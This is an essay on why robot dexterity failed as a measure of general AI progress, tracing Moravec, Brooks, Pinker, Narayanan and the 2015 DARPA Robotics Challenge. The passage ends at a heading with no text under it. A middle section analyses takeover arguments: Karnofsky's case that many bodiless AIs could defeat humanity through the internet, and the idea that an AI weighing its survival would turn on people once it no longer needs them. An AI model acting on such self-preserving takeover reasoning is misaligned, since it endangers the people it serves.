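# Robot motor skills as a measure of AI progress, and why the measure failed

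## What it means to measure AI by what robots can do

People have long judged progress in artificial intelligence (AI) partly by the physical tasks robots can do, such as crossing rough ground, climbing stairs, picking up a cup, or folding a shirt. For decades robots did these things badly or not at all. Many researchers and commentators took this as a sign that AI with the general abilities of a person was far off, and that AI capable of threatening people was even further off.

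By late 2026, robots' motor skills looked like a poor measure of AI progress. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, described the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Yet a month before the announcement, Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University wrote in Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot system could reliably take a family's laundry from the basket to the ironed pile. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready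 to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reported that some San Francisco residents could hire a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour in a pilot scheme, but that experts expected wider adoption to take years.

AI can prove research theorems, but nobody sells a robot that an ordinary household could trust with its chores. This means that either robot skills or the ability to prove theorems is a poor guide to AI in general.

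### Basic terms

*Locomotion* is moving a body from place to place, such as by walking, running or climbing. *Manipulation* is changing the position or state of objects, such as by grasping, folding or inserting them. Progress in one is a poor guide to progress in the other. In 2026 a humanoid robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record, but robots still had trouble handling shirts. Fung attributes the difference, on Robohub, to the fact that a running track is predictable, whereas a T-shirt changes shape as soon as something lifts one corner.

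*Dexterity* is skilled, reliable manipulation of varied objects, usually with hands. A machine that can fold only one kind of towel on one table, and succeeds half the time, is not dexterous. Good hands alone are not enough either. The company 1X gave its home robot NEO tendon-driven hands that can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026) judged in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

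*General AI* means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, though definitions differ on whether physical tasks count. A *language model* is a program that learns to predict text by training on a huge amount of text. With further training, it can hold a conversation, write software or work on a proof. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

Two training methods recur in the history of both robots and language models. In *imitation learning*, a system learns to copy recorded demonstrations, such as a person steering a robot arm. In *reinforcement learning*, it learns by trial and error against a score, which might reward a robot for staying upright or a language model for a proof that passes a checker. Because both fields use both methods, the gap between AI's progress on proving theorems and on doing laundry can't be explained simply by one field lacking the other's techniques.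 But the fields had very different supplies of examples, because nobody had kept a record of manual work comparable to the written material available for training language models. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) credits much of the success of language models to this existing material, which included a substantial fraction of all the books ever written.

A *proxy* is something people measure because it is easier to observe than what they want to know. People tend to use proxies for general AI because nobody has a way to measure it directly, whereas anyone can see whether a robot drops a plate. A *milestone* is a named task that people take to mark a stage of AI progress once it is achieved.

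### Three claims that people run together

The argument from clumsy robots usually contains some mixture of these:

1. General intelligence requires motor skill.
2. Motor skill will arrive before general intelligence.
3. An AI without a capable body cannot be dangerous.

The most ambitious claim is that general intelligence requires motor skill. Its best-known source is the tradition around Moravec's paradox, the idea that what people find hard is easy for computers and the reverse. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that human reasoning rests on much older skills of sensing and moving. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, is scornful of the paradox but takes up this part of it, and speculates that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a system could learn without the older skills. If that is right, and if those skills have to include control of a body,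 then a general AI with very poor motor skills is impossible. Narayanan does not go that far. The older skills that reasoning needs might be common sense about objects and people, which a system could perhaps learn from text and video without ever holding anything.

We can also make motor skills a requirement for general AI by including physical tasks in its definition. A system that can't fold laundry then doesn't qualify, whatever else it can do. That definition is legitimate, but it doesn't help predict when AI will be able to run a company or design a weapon.

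The claim that dexterous robots will come before general AI is weaker than the claim that general intelligence requires motor skill. Most children can climb stairs before they can read, yet a child who will never climb stairs can still learn to read. Similarly, dexterous robots might have come first for reasons unrelated to the nature of intelligence, such as more money, better hardware or more easily available training data. Anyone who thinks general intelligence requires motor skill should expect motor skill to come no later, but a forecaster can expect robots to come first without believing that intelligence requires motor skill. Such a forecaster could be wrong about the order without having been wrong about how the mind works.

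The claim about danger is logically separate from both, since someone could believe that general AI will arrive next year and that it will be harmless as long as it stays in a data centre. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay that argues against this view, describes it as the belief that strong AI is not very worrying so long as nobody puts it inside robot bodies, because it would have so few ways to affect the real world. This reasoning seems to be common among newcomers. Another online essay, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, says that people new to the debate tend to fix on computers' lack of arms and legs.

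Measuring AI by what robots can do involves two different ideas. One is that a program has limited reach because it can't touch anything. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, answers this with a thought experiment in which a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet tries to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People on Earth would have good reason to worry, so they should also worry about a comparable number of AIs without bodies. The comparison seems right as far as it goes, since much of what happens in the world starts with a message, a payment or a piece of code. But it assumes very large numbers of AIs at human level, so it doesn't show that a single chatbot is dangerous.

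The other thought, also part of the example argument in *Memetic Judo #2*, is that an AI would probably not turn against people while it needed them to maintain its servers and power supply. Karnofsky's thought experiment is a weaker reply to this, because the people on the other planet presumably have their own power stations. Robot skill does matter here. Newman describes a widespread belief in San Francisco that humanoid robots will soon do all physical work, including building more of themselves. If they could, an AI would no longer need human technicians, and clumsy robots are direct evidence that they can't yet. But dependence could at most restrain an AI that weighs its own survival. It would not stop a person from using an AI to cause harm, or a system from doing damage by mistake.

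Together, the three claims form a reassuring argument: robots can't do the dishes, so general AI is far away, so there is nothing to fear yet. Each of the two inferences needs its own support.

### When a missing skill is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, helps to show where the disagreement lies. Take someone who starts from even odds that general AI is near, where "near" means within some stated period, say ten years. This person then looks at the robots and finds them clumsy. How far should the odds move? That depends on two numbers: the probability of clumsy robots if general AI is near, and the probability of clumsy robots if it is not. The rule is

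odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of clumsy robots if near ÷ probability of clumsy robots if not near).

Suppose the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.98. Their ratio is about 0.92, so even odds become 0.92 to 1, and the chance that general AI is near falls from 50% to about 48%. Now suppose, with the same robots and the same even odds, that the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.95. The ratio is about 0.21, and the chance falls to about 17%.

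| Probability of clumsy robots if general AI is near | Probability of clumsy robots if it is not | Chance it is near, after seeing clumsy robots | Chance it is near, after seeing dexterous robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 48% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 17% | 94% |

The two rows differ little in the second column, because both sides agree that robots will probably be clumsy if general AI is a long way off. They disagree about the first column, which is whether robots would still be unable to load a dishwasher if general AI were close. Anyone who concludes from clumsy robots that general AI is a long way off is using only the second column and ignoring the number in dispute.

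The last column shows that a person can shrug at clumsy robots and still treat dexterous ones as big news, with no inconsistency. (The 83% is fragile. It rests on a guess that dexterous robots have only a 2% chance of appearing while general AI is still far away, and raising the guess to 5% brings the answer down to 67%.)

The main justification for 0.2 would be the claim about requirement or the claim about order. If the same underlying ability produces both dexterity and good reasoning, or if good robots are easier to achieve than general AI, then robots should already be good when general AI is close. Even then, today's clumsiness is much stronger evidence against general AI next year than against general AI in a decade, because ten years is long enough for robots to improve a lot first.

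The case for 0.9 is that machines have never followed the human ranking of what is easy and what is hard. Erdil (2024) writes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that researchers have seen at best a weak correlation between how difficult a task is for people and how difficult it is for AI. If so, a ten-year-old's ability to fold a shirt is a poor reason to think that machines must learn to fold shirts before they can prove theorems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also supports this case, but only to a limited extent. Narayanan distinguishes closed domains, where the rules are complete and a machine can check its own answers, from open ones such as law, and Lean makes mathematics unusually closed. A sceptic can therefore accept the proof and still hold that general AI, which would need to handle open domains too, is not near.

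One way to misuse the rule, even with the right numbers, is to count the same evidence more than once. A robot that can't fold a shirt probably can't make a bed or pack a suitcase either, for much the same reasons. If we treat ten such failures as independent, each of them weak evidence with a ratio of 0.92, the chance that general AI is near drops from 50% to about 30%. Most of that drop is unjustified, because the other nine failures add little information after the first.

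People can also misread the robots. Newman points out that outsiders mostly depend on demonstration videos, because there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT for them to try. A company may show the one success from a hundred attempts, arrange the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't handle, or edit the video to make the robot look faster and steadier than it is. An impressive video is likely to appear whether or not the robot is dependable, so it should barely change anyone's estimate. Newman finds public competitions more useful because entrants have less chance to pick their best take.

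### What would count as the proxy failing

Robot skill can mislead as a measure of AI progress in two ways. Robots might become highly skilled while AI remained narrow, which would cause a false alarm. The cases that follow mainly concern false comfort, where people relax because robots are still clumsy, but the AI progress they were watching for happens anyway.

The strict test would be to wait for general AI and then look at what robots can do. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the two rows of the table, and then learns that general AI was near at a time when robots were clumsy. That outcome has a probability of 0.9 under the first row and 0.2 under the second, so their credence in the first row should rise from 50% to about 82%. One such case would be good evidence, but not proof. However, nobody agrees on when general AI has arrived, or even on what would show that it is near.

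After the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, wrote that people had named this proof in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams, who reports the remark, allows that Yudkowsky may be right, but also that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In that case, models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. With a mathematical milestone, as with a robotic one, we have to ask how likely the result would be if dangerous AI were not near.

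A more usable criterion is the order in which abilities arrive. People who used robots as a measure expected other abilities, such as fluent conversation, professional programming and original mathematics, to arrive with dexterity or after it. The proxy fails for general AI if those abilities arrive so far ahead of dexterity that someone watching only robots would have been badly wrong about them. Observers can check this without settling what general AI is, and the check is most convincing where a forecaster wrote down dates beforehand. Such a failure would count most strongly against the claim that these abilities arrive with or after dexterity. The claim that general AI requires dexterity could still hold if AI stalled short of general ability until robots caught up.

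Measuring danger requires yet another criterion. Robot skill fails as a measure of danger if an AI without a body can do serious harm or give serious help to a person who intends it. It doesn't matter whether general AI has arrived. Nor does it matter whether the AI could do the physical work itself, if it can explain the work to a person who can.

Robot skill is still a useful measure of physical automation, meaning the replacement of human bodily work by machines, because it measures this almost directly. Someone who wants to know when robots will take over cleaning, care work or warehouse jobs should look at how well robots do those jobs. On Robohub, Fung suggests asking whether a robot can deal with an unfamiliar object, whether it can notice its own mistake and recover, and how long it can work before a person has to step in. If robots do poorly on these questions, that is good evidence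 that they are not about to replace warehouse workers this year, even if AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in the same year.

Robots' current abilities are weaker evidence about the year after. Narayanan warns that treating robotics as permanently hard also gives false comfort, using the example of computer vision, which people used to cite alongside robotics as inherently difficult for machines. Around 2012 and 2013, object recognition improved sharply, thanks to methods whose main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s but became practical only with suitable chips.

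## Moravec and Brooks: the argument from seeing and walking

From the 1960s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a computer without a body could not think as people do. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Hubert Dreyfus*, a machine with human-like intelligence would need a body more or less like ours and an upbringing in a society more or less like ours. Dreyfus also doubted that robots would work, which AI researchers found easier to mock. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) singled out the claim that a computer-controlled arm could never move fast enough to play ping-pong.

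The claim about ping-pong has little to do with the claim about bodies, since a robot could return every serve without understanding anything. The claim about bodies is hard to use as a measure of progress because it includes no milestones between a machine with no body and a machine that has lived a human life. Two roboticists, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks, supplied some milestones.

### Moravec's one-year-old

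Moravec worked for much of the 1970s on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera and a remote mainframe computer. It could cross a cluttered room one metre at a time, but the computer needed about 15 minutes to work out each step. Moravec (1984) reported in *Robots That Rove* that the whole crossing took about five hours, which was also how long the batteries lasted.

Moravec thought this was the right kind of problem to work on because in nature "intelligence seems to follow from mobility". Plants and clams stay put and show little sign of thought, whereas octopuses move about and evolved large brains independently of our ancestors. An animal that travels keeps meeting new situations, and a bad response can kill it, so natural selection favours animals that respond well. He concluded that mobile robots were the most likely route to machines with common sense.

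This is decent evidence about animals but weak evidence about machines that nobody breeds for survival. A language model doesn't move around, but it learns from text written by people who did.

Moravec's best-known remark, from his book *Mind Children* (1988), is that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around was hard and perhaps impossible. This difference had surprised the field. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. Researchers at MIT and Stanford then attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalled that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

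Moravec's explanation was that evolution has organised large parts of the brain very efficiently for seeing and moving, because our ancestors' survival depended on them for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we aren't very good at it. We failed to notice because, before computers, we had no competition. On this account, computers look good at chess mainly because people set a low standard.

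Moravec added that reasoning is only the "thinnest veneer of human thought", and that it works only because much older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. This claim is separate from the claim that reasoning is easier to build than walking, and the two have opposite implications for what a clumsy robot shows about AI. If reasoning is easier to build, machines should reason well while they still walk badly, so a robot's clumsiness is little reason to doubt that AI can reason. But if reasoning depends on the older skills, a machine without them should reason badly about anything outside a board game. People who cite the paradox to show that general AI is far off need the claim about dependence, because the claim about difficulty, taken alone, counts against their conclusion.

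Moravec believed both, and he reconciled them by counting common sense among the hard things. He wrote in 1991 that programs of the time had none. A medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

### His estimate of the computing power of a brain

Moravec thought that machines saw badly mostly because their computers were far too slow, and he tried to work out by how much. He started from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its circuitry better than that of any other major part of the human nervous system. The retina detects edges and motion, and robot vision programs did something similar. By comparing them, he estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match one retina. He then scaled up to the whole brain by the number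 of nerve cells, a factor of about 10,000:

10⁹ operations per second × 10⁴ = 10¹³, or ten trillion operations per second.

Moravec's estimate was rough, and he changed it more than once. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that it was one trillion in the 1970s. In the 1990s he raised it to 100 trillion, after scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of cells, since cells elsewhere in the brain tend to be larger. Such changes have a limited effect on the predicted date. In 1991 he reckoned that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that pace a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years.

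The same pace gave him a forecast. He judged that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world. A millionfold gap is two thousandfold gaps, so it would close in about forty years. Moravec set out what he expected along the way:

| Period | What robots would do | Comparison he drew |
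|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Move around and handle most objects, following fixed programs | Reptile |
| 2010–2020 | Adjust their behaviour through reward and punishment | Small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Rehearse a task in simulation before doing it | Monkey |
| 2030–2040 | Combine all this with a reasoning program | Human, in most abilities |

According to a description of the book carried by the Social Science Research Council, Moravec expected machines to match people "within forty years", in perceiving and acting as well as in reasoning. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities. He thought that seeing and walking were very hard but that robots would manage them within his readers' lifetimes, so he did not share the pessimism that people later attached to his remark.

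Moravec's hardware forecast did well. *Mind Children* predicted that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would perform ten trillion operations per second before 2010. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech had passed that speed by 2004 with 1,100 connected Apple computers, for about $6 million.

Moravec's predictions about robots were much less accurate. He expected the first generation, due by 2010, to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. According to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), no existing system can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make an omelette, and the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs human help. He was close on reasoning. He expected reasoning programs of about 2031 to be "quite superhuman", and by November 2026 Claude had helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis.

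In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about Moravec's forecasts, the economist Robin Hanson objected that an ability limited by knowledge need not improve as fast as processing speed. This may explain why progress fell short of the forecasts. Cheap computing was probably necessary for good robots, but someone still had to find out how to control a hand, or how to get a machine to learn to control one.

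### Brooks and the insect-like robots

Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, shared Moravec's view of evolution and used it to make a stronger argument. Brooks (1990) proposed in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world through its own sensors and motors. He was arguing against the assumption that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols, with cameras and motors as accessories to be added later.

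Brooks supported this with a timeline of evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and mammals 250 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, so on these figures writing has existed for about one part in 700,000 of the history of life. Brooks inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He considered this the hard part because it had taken up most of evolutionary history.

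This argument, far more than Moravec's remark, makes robots a measure of progress towards general AI. If nearly all the difficulty lies in moving and sensing, then nearly all the work remains to be done while machines can't get around a kitchen, however well they play chess. The argument also implies that human-level AI should follow quickly once robots are as capable as animals.

Brooks considered an opposite reading of his timetable, in which progress sped up after evolution produced symbols because symbols were the key invention, so AI researchers might be able to start with them. He rejected this because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots built his way. That was good evidence about how to build a mobile robot in 1990, but it didn't test whether a machine could learn language or mathematics without moving. Researchers later took a very similar shortcut with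 language models.

His own robots used what he called the *subsumption architecture*, a stack of simple control layers that each connect sensing directly to action. The bottom layer of the first robot, Allen, avoided obstacles. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance, and added the pushes together. A wall one metre to the left pushed with strength 1 and a wall two metres to the right with strength ¼, so Allen moved right. A second layer picked a random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third headed for distant places. Both added their preferred direction to the pushes from the bottom layer, so Allen could wander or travel without running into things.

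A higher layer could also override signals from a lower one, but each message held for only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds in most of the robots. The higher layer had to keep sending its message to stay in control, so if it failed, the simpler behaviour took over again almost at once.

Herbert, a more ambitious machine, wandered through offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. One set of behaviours drove the robot until its arm was lined up with a can. The arm began to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also accept a can handed to it, although nobody had written a program for this. No part of Herbert sent another part a message that it had found a can. Genghis, a six-legged walker weighing one kilogram, crossed rough ground with no central model of its body, or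 even of a single leg.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks generalised from such machines. He argued that researchers who looked closely at what a particular task demands would find that it needs little or no internal description of the world. He proposed building complete creatures, at first roughly as capable as insects, and adding abilities one layer at a time.

Brooks's approach had real but modest successes. He went on to co-found iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. But in 1990 he listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours in one machine as an unsolved problem, and he admitted that he, like his opponents, was relying on hope for more sophisticated tasks. He also wrote that "typed input and output are no longer of interest" because they have no physical grounding, but ChatGPT later began as a system with typed input and output.

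A defender of Brooks can fairly reply that he was attacking hand-written symbol systems, not language models, and that language models are grounded indirectly because they learn from text written by people with bodies. But if a machine can get its grounding this way, its own motor skills don't indicate how well it can reason.

When people objected that his robots couldn't do some task, Brooks replied that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb mountains, and that an elephant may have an intelligence worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. By the same standard, a theorem prover that can't fold a shirt may be intelligent too.

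### Pinker's list of safe jobs

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the idea to a wider public in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He wrote that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples of easy problems were things a four-year-old can do, such as recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. He concluded that intelligent machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure for decades.

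Gardeners and cooks have been fairly safe from robots for three decades. Receptionists were a poor example of a safe job, because phone menus and websites took over part of their work without needing to move around. A machine can take over the easy tasks in a job and leave a smaller job behind. Pinker was also too quick to say that analysts and engineers were at risk. The programs of 1994 could do some of their calculations, but not the reading, writing and judgement that made up the rest of their work.

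Recent work partly supports his ordering. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had a language model score about 19,000 work tasks on features that ought to make them easy or hard to automate, regardless of what today's systems can do. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least. The scores agree fairly well with an earlier index that also used AI ratings (a correlation of 0.72). But they are predictions and don't measure actual job losses. They also can't confirm Moravec's paradox, because the theory behind the index assumes it.

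Pinker expected machines to take over office work while they were still bad at gardening. So someone who believed him in 1994 had no reason to assume office jobs were safe until robots could garden.

### Does the age of a skill predict its difficulty?

The evolutionary argument has two steps. The first is that skills that evolved long ago are highly refined in people, so a machine has to meet a high standard. The second is that whatever took evolution a long time will also take engineers a long time.

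The claim about the human standard is plausible. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) frames it in terms of survival instead of age, arguing that people are good at what their ancestors needed and poor at almost everything else, including chess, which isn't a hard problem computationally. Schaal looks for evidence of this in differences between people. Nearly everyone without a disability walks about equally well, but mathematical ability varies enormously, which suggests that evolution has refined our ability to walk but has had little effect on our ability to do mathematics.

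The claim about engineers is much weaker, because the time evolution took is a poor measure of difficulty. Evolution did not follow a planned order, so a skill may be old simply because it was useful early. Sensing brightness, for example, is among the oldest abilities of living things, and any cheap camera can do it. Engineers also have methods that evolution lacked, such as putting a robot on wheels or training a program on millions of recorded examples.

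Ranking skills by age and expecting machines to master the youngest first would also have put several of them in the wrong order. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old, and Go and conversation are far more recent. Yet the leap in object recognition came about three years before a program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and about a decade before ChatGPT could hold a fluent conversation. Among the oldest skills, robots have lately done well at running but not at handling soft objects.

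Language is an especially difficult case for Brooks's argument. Programmers failed for decades to get machines to use it, and the systems that eventually succeeded could not move or sense. Brooks was right that language evolved recently, but he expected it to be simple only after machines had learned to do both.

A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Narayanan writes for, gave a better explanation in a comment, one that doesn't depend on evolution. A chess position fits into 32 bytes, because each of the 64 squares needs only four bits to record which piece, if any, is on it. The reader argues that even exabytes (billions of gigabytes) are not enough to fully describe the physical state of a flower. Machines do well where people have reduced a problem to a few symbols and rules. This accounts for chess and algebra, and perhaps for text, which is also a string of symbols. It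 explains less well why machines learned to recognise photographs, which hold a great deal of information.

### Narayanan's objection: nobody took a fair sample

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for AI, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. AI researchers instead consider the tasks that interest them.

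Tasks can be easy or hard for people, and easy or hard for AI, which makes four combinations. Narayanan says that researchers pay attention to only two. They care about tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, such as playing football, because people's ability to do them shows that they are possible. They also care about tasks that people find hard and machines find easy, such as searching the web, because those make money. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, because there is nothing left to discover, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or picking hit songs, because nobody makes progress on them.

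An invented example illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and tasks that are easy for people are usually easy for AI too. Suppose also that researchers discuss 80% of the tasks in the two interesting groups and 1% of those in the two dull ones.

| | Easy for AI, all tasks | Hard for AI, all tasks | Easy for AI, discussed | Hard for AI, discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
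| Easy for people | 400 | 100 | 4 | 80 |
| Hard for people | 100 | 400 | 80 | 4 |

Of the 500 tasks that people find easy, 100 (20%) are hard for AI. Researchers discuss only 84 of those 500, and 80 of the 84 (95%) are hard for AI. This selection alone changes the correlation between human and machine difficulty from +0.6 across all tasks to about −0.9 across the discussed ones. Someone who knew only the discussed tasks would think that Moravec's paradox almost always holds.

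The example shows only that selection could produce the whole pattern. Nobody knows the actual numbers, and they may not exist, because they depend on how we divide up tasks. Measuring an image's brightness and contrast could count as one easy task or two. Narayanan has a good case that the evidence for the paradox is poor, but he can't show that a fair sample would refute it, because nobody has defined one.

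Another reader of AI as Normal Technology disputed his examples, objecting that football is hard for most people to learn and that searching the web is merely tedious. "Hard" can mean that something takes years of practice, takes a lot of time, or is unpleasant, and a task can change groups depending on which meaning we use.

The best reply to Narayanan accepts that the tasks were selected but denies that this matters. One commenter wrote that the paradox was meant to describe only the problems AI researchers took on, and that among those, the ones a small child can do remained unsolved the longest. Moravec's history supports this. Researchers connected arms and cameras to computers in the 1960s because they expected their successful reasoning programs to benefit from contact with the real world. They didn't yet know the problem would be hard, so they can't have chosen it for that reason.

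That supports the paradox as a description of AI from roughly the 1960s to the 1990s, but doesn't make it a reliable forecast. People who still use the paradox tend to update its list of examples. *NeuroAI and Beyond* includes recognising a face across a room among the tasks that Moravec found extraordinarily hard for computers, then says that the pattern "holds in a new form", with weaknesses in real-time sensing, control and physical interaction. If people remove each skill from the list once machines acquire it, the list will always contain things that machines can't do.

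### Was reasoning ever easy?

Narayanan also denies the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for computers. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned actions for Shakey, a robot of about 1970 that pushed blocks around a specially simplified room. Such programs worked where someone had specified all the rules in advance, but they were brittle and went wrong on real problems. Narayanan says that IBM's Watson later disappointed in much the same way. Reasoning about open-ended situations takes common sense, which is supposed to be hard for computers, so the paradox holds only for reasoning in tasks like chess.

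The criticism is historically accurate, and Moravec would have agreed with much of it, as his example of the antibiotic and the bicycle shows. It applies better to people who took success at chess as a sign that machines would soon reason well about everything.

But Narayanan also made claims about the present that no longer hold in mathematics. He wrote that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, and that AI able to replace human expertise was still "very much unsolved" in open-ended fields such as scientific research. Ten months later Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Lean makes a proof easy to check, but it can't suggest which ideas to try, and in more than 160 years no mathematician had found ones that worked.

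Narayanan, who was more careful about the reasons, listed a lack of verifiers among the possible limits on AI reasoning. By verifiers he meant ways to get fast and accurate feedback on whether an answer is good. An AI can play millions of games of chess and learn from each result, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments that way. This explanation implies that AI would become good at mathematics well before law, without any reference to the age of the human brain. It also fits robots, which get clear feedback when they drop a glass, but only slowly, one glass at a time.

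## The 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge and the robots that later outran people

In June 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the Pentagon, held the final of its Robotics Challenge at a fairground in Pomona, California. It had started the contest because the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident had exposed a lack of robots that could work where people couldn't safely go. DARPA acknowledged after the first day, in *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015), that "robot after robot teetered and fell". Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that a compilation of the falls drew 1.4 million views in a month, and many people took it as a verdict on AI.

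### Eight tasks in an hour

Each robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door and go through it, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, get past rubble or debris, and climb stairs. Each task was worth one point, and the faster team won ties. Every team got two attempts, one on each day.

DARPA had originally planned a harder competition. According to Erik Sofge's Popular Science article *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*, the 2012 plan had robots climbing a ladder and breaking through a concrete wall. In the final, they climbed four stairs and cut a hole big enough for a person's head. One surprise task was to move a plug from one socket to another, but the plug had no prongs and magnets held it in place. Sofge guessed that his kindergarten-age daughter could have finished the course in ten minutes.

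Of the 23 teams in the challenge, 19 scored at least one point and 10 scored more than half the points (Andra Keay, *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, Robohub, 2015). Three robots completed every task. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes 28 seconds, followed by the robot from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida at 50 minutes 26 seconds and Carnegie Mellon University's CHIMP at 55 minutes 15 seconds (Spice, *Robot Finishes Third In DARPA Robotics Challenge*, 2015). KAIST's robot could walk, but on flat ground it knelt and rolled on wheels. CHIMP had tank-like treads on all four limbs.

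In the 2013 trials, tethers caught any robot that lost its balance, but the 2015 final had no tethers. Most robots that fell lay there until people hoisted them up, which usually lost them ten minutes, and only CHIMP got back up without help. Doors gave the most trouble. Some robots stood in front of the door for most of the round, and others opened it and then fell on the way through. MIT's robot earned a point by falling across a finish line. IHMC's robot completed all eight tasks and then fell while waving to the crowd.

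### How much people steered the robots

The robots' operators sat in a garage on the other side of the fairground and could see the course only through the robots' sensors. To make the robots do more for themselves, DARPA degraded the radio link once a robot had gone indoors. Brad Templeton's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA's Robotics Challenge* (Robohub, 2015) describes a slow channel that carried 9,600 bits per second and a fast one that opened for a second at a time, at intervals of up to 30 seconds. A one-megabyte photograph would have taken about 14 minutes to arrive on the slow channel, so the operators typically waited for a burst, studied the pictures and 3D scans, told the robot where to put its hand or feet, and waited for another burst to find out what had happened. For much of the time that the robots stood still, their operators were thinking about what to do.

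Teams differed in how much control they gave their robots. *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) reports that MIT's operators could point to an area that might contain a lever and let the robot plan its own movements. The German team NimbRo used nine people to control its robot during different tasks. Gill Pratt, who ran the contest for DARPA, told Knight that the robots were "mostly just puppets".

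Atkeson and colleagues, some of whom had competed in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, collected the teams' own accounts and found that no robot was fully remote-controlled or fully autonomous. The legged robots kept their own balance and planned their own steps, which operators could correct. But people usually had to locate the valve or the door handle, and no robot could have acted on an instruction such as "turn valve 204 anticlockwise".

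People caused many of the failures, according to the same accounts. Operators on all of the top six teams made serious errors that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Other failures came from software bugs, or from small differences between the course and the practice copies teams had built. KAIST had trouble because a drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had trained with. A Japanese robot fell after its estimate of the ground height was off by four centimetres. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too fast.

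### Closed doors and sounder sleep

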